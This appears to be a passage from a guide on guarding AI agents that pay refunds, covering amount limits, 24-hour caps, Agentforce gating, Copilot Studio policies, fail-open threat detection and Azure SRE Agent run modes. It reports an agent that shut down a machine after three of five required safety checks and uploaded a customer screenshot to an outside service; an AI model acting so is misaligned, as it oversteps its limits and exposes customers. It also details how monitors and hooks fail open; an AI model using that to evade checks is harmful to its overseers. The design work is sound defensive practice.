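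Tasks work the same way for changes to records. For example, an agent can ask a clerk to look into duplicate accounts instead of merging them itself.

### Automatic refunds up to $500

The workflow in Bertram's tutorial automatically approves refunds up to $500 and sends larger ones to a person. After a model extracts the details from the email, a condition checks that the request type is "Refund" and the amount is no more than 500.

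This rule can break because models often return a number as text, and the condition can't compare the text "450" with the number 500. The step fails and neither branch runs, so the refund is neither paid nor sent to a reviewer. Bertram fixes this by converting the amount to a whole number first. The builder should test $449.99 as well as $450, since the conversion may fail on amounts with cents.

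Bertram's rule sends urgent requests to a person whatever their amount, but the tutorial's condition checks only the type and the amount. An urgent $450 refund would therefore go through automatically unless the builder adds a check for urgency.

A missing amount could do more damage. Bertram's prompt tells the model to return 0 when an amount doesn't apply. If the hotel writes "please refund our order" without giving a figure, the model might return 0, which is below 500. If a later step then refunds the full price of the order, the hotel gets $12,000 without approval. The flow should get the amount it is about to pay from the order system, check it, and stop if it is missing or zero.

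Bertram warns against using a model's confidence score to skip the human stage for decisions about money. A $500 limit avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the score. But the limit doesn't test whether the customer is telling the truth, so the retailer will pay some false claims, which it accepts because each one is small.

### A cap on the total

Suppose 40 emails arrive on Saturday night, each asking for a $450 refund for a broken coffee grinder. Every request passes the $500 rule, and by Sunday morning the retailer has paid $18,000. That is more than the hotel's $12,000 refund, which needed a supervisor's approval.

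The rule fails here because it applies to each refund separately. Forty small claims may come from one fraudster with 40 email addresses or from a faulty batch of grinders. In either case, a person should review the claims before the retailer pays them all.

A retailer can cap the total refunded automatically. Suppose these refunds normally come to about $2,000 a day, and the highest daily total in the past year was $4,300. The retailer sets the cap at $5,000 for any 24 hours. Before each automatic payment, the flow adds the new refund to those from the past 24 hours, including any it has started but not confirmed. If the total would exceed $5,000, the flow sends the request for approval instead.

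The table assumes that no other refunds have used up part of the cap.

| Requests | With only the $500 rule | With the $5,000 cap as well |
|---|---|---|
| 40 claims of $450 in one night | Pays $18,000 | Pays 11 claims ($4,950) and holds 29 ($13,050) |
| 60 valid claims of $140 after a kettle recall | Pays $8,400 | Pays 35 claims ($4,900) and delays 25 ($3,500) |
| One false $450 claim a day for 40 days | Pays $18,000 | Pays $18,000 |
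| The hotel's single $12,000 claim | Asks the supervisor | Asks the supervisor |

In the recall, the cap probably makes 25 honest customers wait until Monday. If the retailer knows about the recall in advance, the supervisor can raise the cap for a few days. A fraudster can also use up the cap on purpose, making every later customer wait. An alert at $3,000 would give someone on call a chance to investigate while the agent can still pay.

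The cap doesn't catch slow fraud. To catch it, the retailer needs a limit per customer, such as $500 in 30 days, and preferably one per receiving account too, since people can easily create new email addresses.

Customers may also split a claim to stay under the limit. In Salesforce's bank-transfer example for Agentforce, the agent offers customers who exceed the transfer limit the option of splitting the amount into several transfers. That may be fine for people moving their own money, but a refund agent that made the same offer would teach claimants to avoid review. The flow should add up all refunds on the same order and apply the $500 limit to the total.

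The cap also needs some care in how the builder counts:

- If it resets at midnight, the agent could pay $4,950 at 11:50 pm and another $4,950 twenty minutes later.
- If two runs both read a total of $4,700 and each pays $300, the total reaches $5,300. The flow has to process payments one at a time or reserve each amount before paying.
- If refunds that the supervisor approved count towards the cap, the hotel's $12,000 would block every small refund for a day.

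### Fixing the order of steps in Agentforce

*Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) lists order refunds among the tasks that must follow strict, predictable steps. In Agent Script, the builder writes some steps as logic, which the software runs without the model, and others as prompts, which the model interprets. If a prompt tells the model to "always run" an action, Salesforce describes that instruction as only "a suggestion".

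The most useful control for refunds is a condition called "available when". It keeps an action off the model's list of tools until a variable has the right value. In the bank-transfer example, the variable "validation_passed" starts as false. The script collects the accounts and the amount, checks the transfer limit and fetches the balance. The variable becomes true and the transfer action appears only if every check succeeds. The action takes the accounts and the amount from stored variables, so the model doesn't fill them in.

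The retailer could hide its refund action in the same way until the script has checked the order, the return window, the amount and the 24-hour total. Salesforce warns that the model must never set the variable, because the check would then depend on the model again.

Several details of Agent Script could still cause a double payment or a wrong total. An action stays available after it runs unless the script hides it again, so the model might call the refund action repeatedly. The "before_reasoning" block runs again after every tool call, which makes it a bad place for a payment. The later "after_reasoning" block doesn't run if an action is set to display its output directly, so a 24-hour total updated there might never rise.

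The script's variables also belong to a session. If each refund email starts its own session, a total kept in a variable starts at zero every time, and the cap never applies. The total has to be stored in a Salesforce record that every run can read.

### Administrators' power to block event triggers

A company may want to decide who can build unattended agents. Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities* states that every maker can use every connector by default, so the analyst could attach an agent to the refunds mailbox without asking anyone.

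An administrator can prevent this with a data policy that blocks the connector named "Microsoft Copilot Studio". According to Microsoft's *Data policy example*, a maker who then tries to add a trigger gets an error and a suggestion to contact an administrator. The policy can cover all environments except a few, so the retailer could allow triggers only in an environment where somebody reviews each agent. Microsoft notes that the block also stops makers from running automated evaluations with an authenticated account, tests that a careful builder would want to run.

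The administrator can also block individual triggers, for example allowing scheduled runs but not runs that start from an email. However, Microsoft automatically suspends existing flows that break a new policy. If an administrator blocks the payment gateway's connector to keep agents from using it, the refund flow that uses the connector may stop too, and a stoppage on a Friday evening might go unnoticed until Monday.

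Copilot Studio now has both native triggers and the older Power Automate ones, so an administrator should try to add one of each after turning on the block.

According to ServiceNow, only someone with the AI agent administrator role can add a trigger to an agentic workflow on its platform, so a customer controls triggers by deciding who gets that role. The closest equivalent in Agentforce is probably restricting who may build and activate the flows that call agents.

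### When an automated check doesn't answer

Software can also review an action when no person is available. Copilot Studio can connect to an external threat-detection service, such as Microsoft Defender, which checks each tool call before it runs. The service receives recent messages, the results of earlier tools, the chosen tool with its inputs, and the model's reason for choosing it, then returns "allow" or "block".

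The service has one second to reply. If it doesn't reply in time, the agent behaves as if the answer had been "allow", according to Microsoft. An attack during an outage at the security provider would therefore go unchecked.

Microsoft's setup instructions describe a setting that lets an administrator choose what happens when the service is late or returns an error. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". But a note in the same instructions says the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second, and it doesn't mention the setting. Most likely the note describes the default or is out of date. An administrator can test this by choosing "Block the query", connecting a test service that waits two seconds before answering, and seeing whether a harmless tool runs.

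The service checks every tool call, so blocking during an outage would stop the agent from even looking up an order. For an agent that pays refunds, a few hours' delay is probably better than unchecked payments. But the setting applies to a whole environment, so it would also stop any chat agents there, which is another reason to give unattended agents their own environment.

When Defender blocks a tool call, Copilot Studio stops the agent and notifies the user, but an unattended run has no user to notify. Defender also creates an alert for the security team, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. If the company hasn't connected Defender's Microsoft 365 connector, Defender still blocks the call, but the alert doesn't appear in the Defender portal.

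A threat-detection service can't replace the rule on amounts. If the payment is inside a flow, the service can inspect the agent's call to that flow but presumably not the payment step. The service also detects attacks, and a politely worded false claim about a grinder may not look like an attack.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and amount

Most of these limits let the agent do what the retailer can undo or afford, and restrict the rest. GitLab, a platform for software developers, sorts agents' tools in a similar way. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, each tool belongs to a category for reading, writing or deleting, and administrators can always allow it, always deny it or require the agent to ask each time. For refunds, the retailer would also base the limit on the amount.

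The main advantage is that people decide before there is a customer waiting or a persuasive email to read. An auditor can check the list without studying the model. The list also applies equally to a model's mistakes and to successful attacks. The errors it lets through should be ones the retailer can recover from.

However, a step that looks harmless can do serious harm in some circumstances. Mehta (2026) makes this argument in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, drawing on a year of running Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating and fixing problems in cloud systems. Restarting a disposable test machine is routine, but restarting one that other systems depend on could be a disaster, even though the command may be the same. Mehta concludes that the risk depends on the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

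Microsoft's team told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case where a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. In another incident, the agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the internet. Reading an image changes nothing, but uploading a customer's screenshot could have leaked private data.

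The refund agent has a similar weakness. Changing a customer's bank details costs nothing and is easy to reverse, so a rule based only on cost and reversibility would let the agent do it. If a fraudster gets the agent to change them just before a valid $450 refund, the money goes to the fraudster.

Mehta proposes a guard outside the agent's reasoning that scores each action on its operation, target and evidence. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead, and all others stop for review. The team is still building the guard, and Mehta calls it the least settled part of the design.

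The retailer can use a simpler solution because its agent has only a few tools. It can sort each tool by the worst outcome the tool could contribute to, which puts bank details off limits to the agent. It can also make the flow pay only when every check has returned a positive result, so that a missing check stops the payment. The same condition would have prevented the shutdown after three checks. Mehta's guard makes more sense for an agent that can run thousands of different commands on live systems, because nobody can list all the dangerous combinations in advance. If the retailer adds a guard too, the guard should be able to hold refunds that the fixed rules would pay, but never release refunds that the rules hold.

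### Review and autonomous modes in Azure SRE Agent

Mehta describes the team's current limits in production as strict: the agent can read, needs a person's approval to make changes, and can't delete anything. Customers get looser defaults. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a review mode, in which the agent asks before it changes cloud infrastructure, and an autonomous mode, in which it acts immediately. A new agent starts in review mode. But each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own setting, which defaults to autonomous, even though these runs are the most likely to start with nobody watching.

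The defaults have also changed. In March 2026, Microsoft listed review as the default mode for incident plans, and setting the whole agent to "review" kept every plan and task from being more autonomous than that. The agent-wide setting now mainly applies to plans and tasks that have no mode of their own. An administrator who set up an agent in spring and still relies on the old limit should check every new plan.

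Even review mode covers only infrastructure, not emails or Teams posts, so a refund agent with the same design could write to customers without approval.

Administrators can add rules that allow a particular tool, deny it, or ask for approval before it runs. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, autonomous mode automatically approves tools that have an "ask" rule. In an unattended run in that mode, "ask" therefore has the same effect as "allow", and only a "deny" rule stops the tool. An administrator can override a "deny" rule with a hook, a custom check that runs before or after a tool.

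Hooks have the same weakness as Copilot Studio's threat detection. If a hook crashes or times out, the tool runs by default. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* warns that this "silently removes the guardrail" and advises administrators to choose "block" for critical checks. A hook that uses a model can also fail by answering in the wrong format. If it returns "block" in a field that the software doesn't read, the action goes ahead.

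Microsoft recommends starting in review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the kinds of action that staff always approve. The retailer could choose its refund limit in the same way. For example, the supervisor might review 300 refunds of up to $500 in the first month and reject three, each for $450. Paying those three automatically would have cost $1,350. At three minutes each, the 300 reviews would have taken her 15 hours, or $600 at $40 an hour, so on those figures a $500 limit for automatic refunds is too high. A $200 limit would have saved her the time spent on smaller refunds without paying any of the three.
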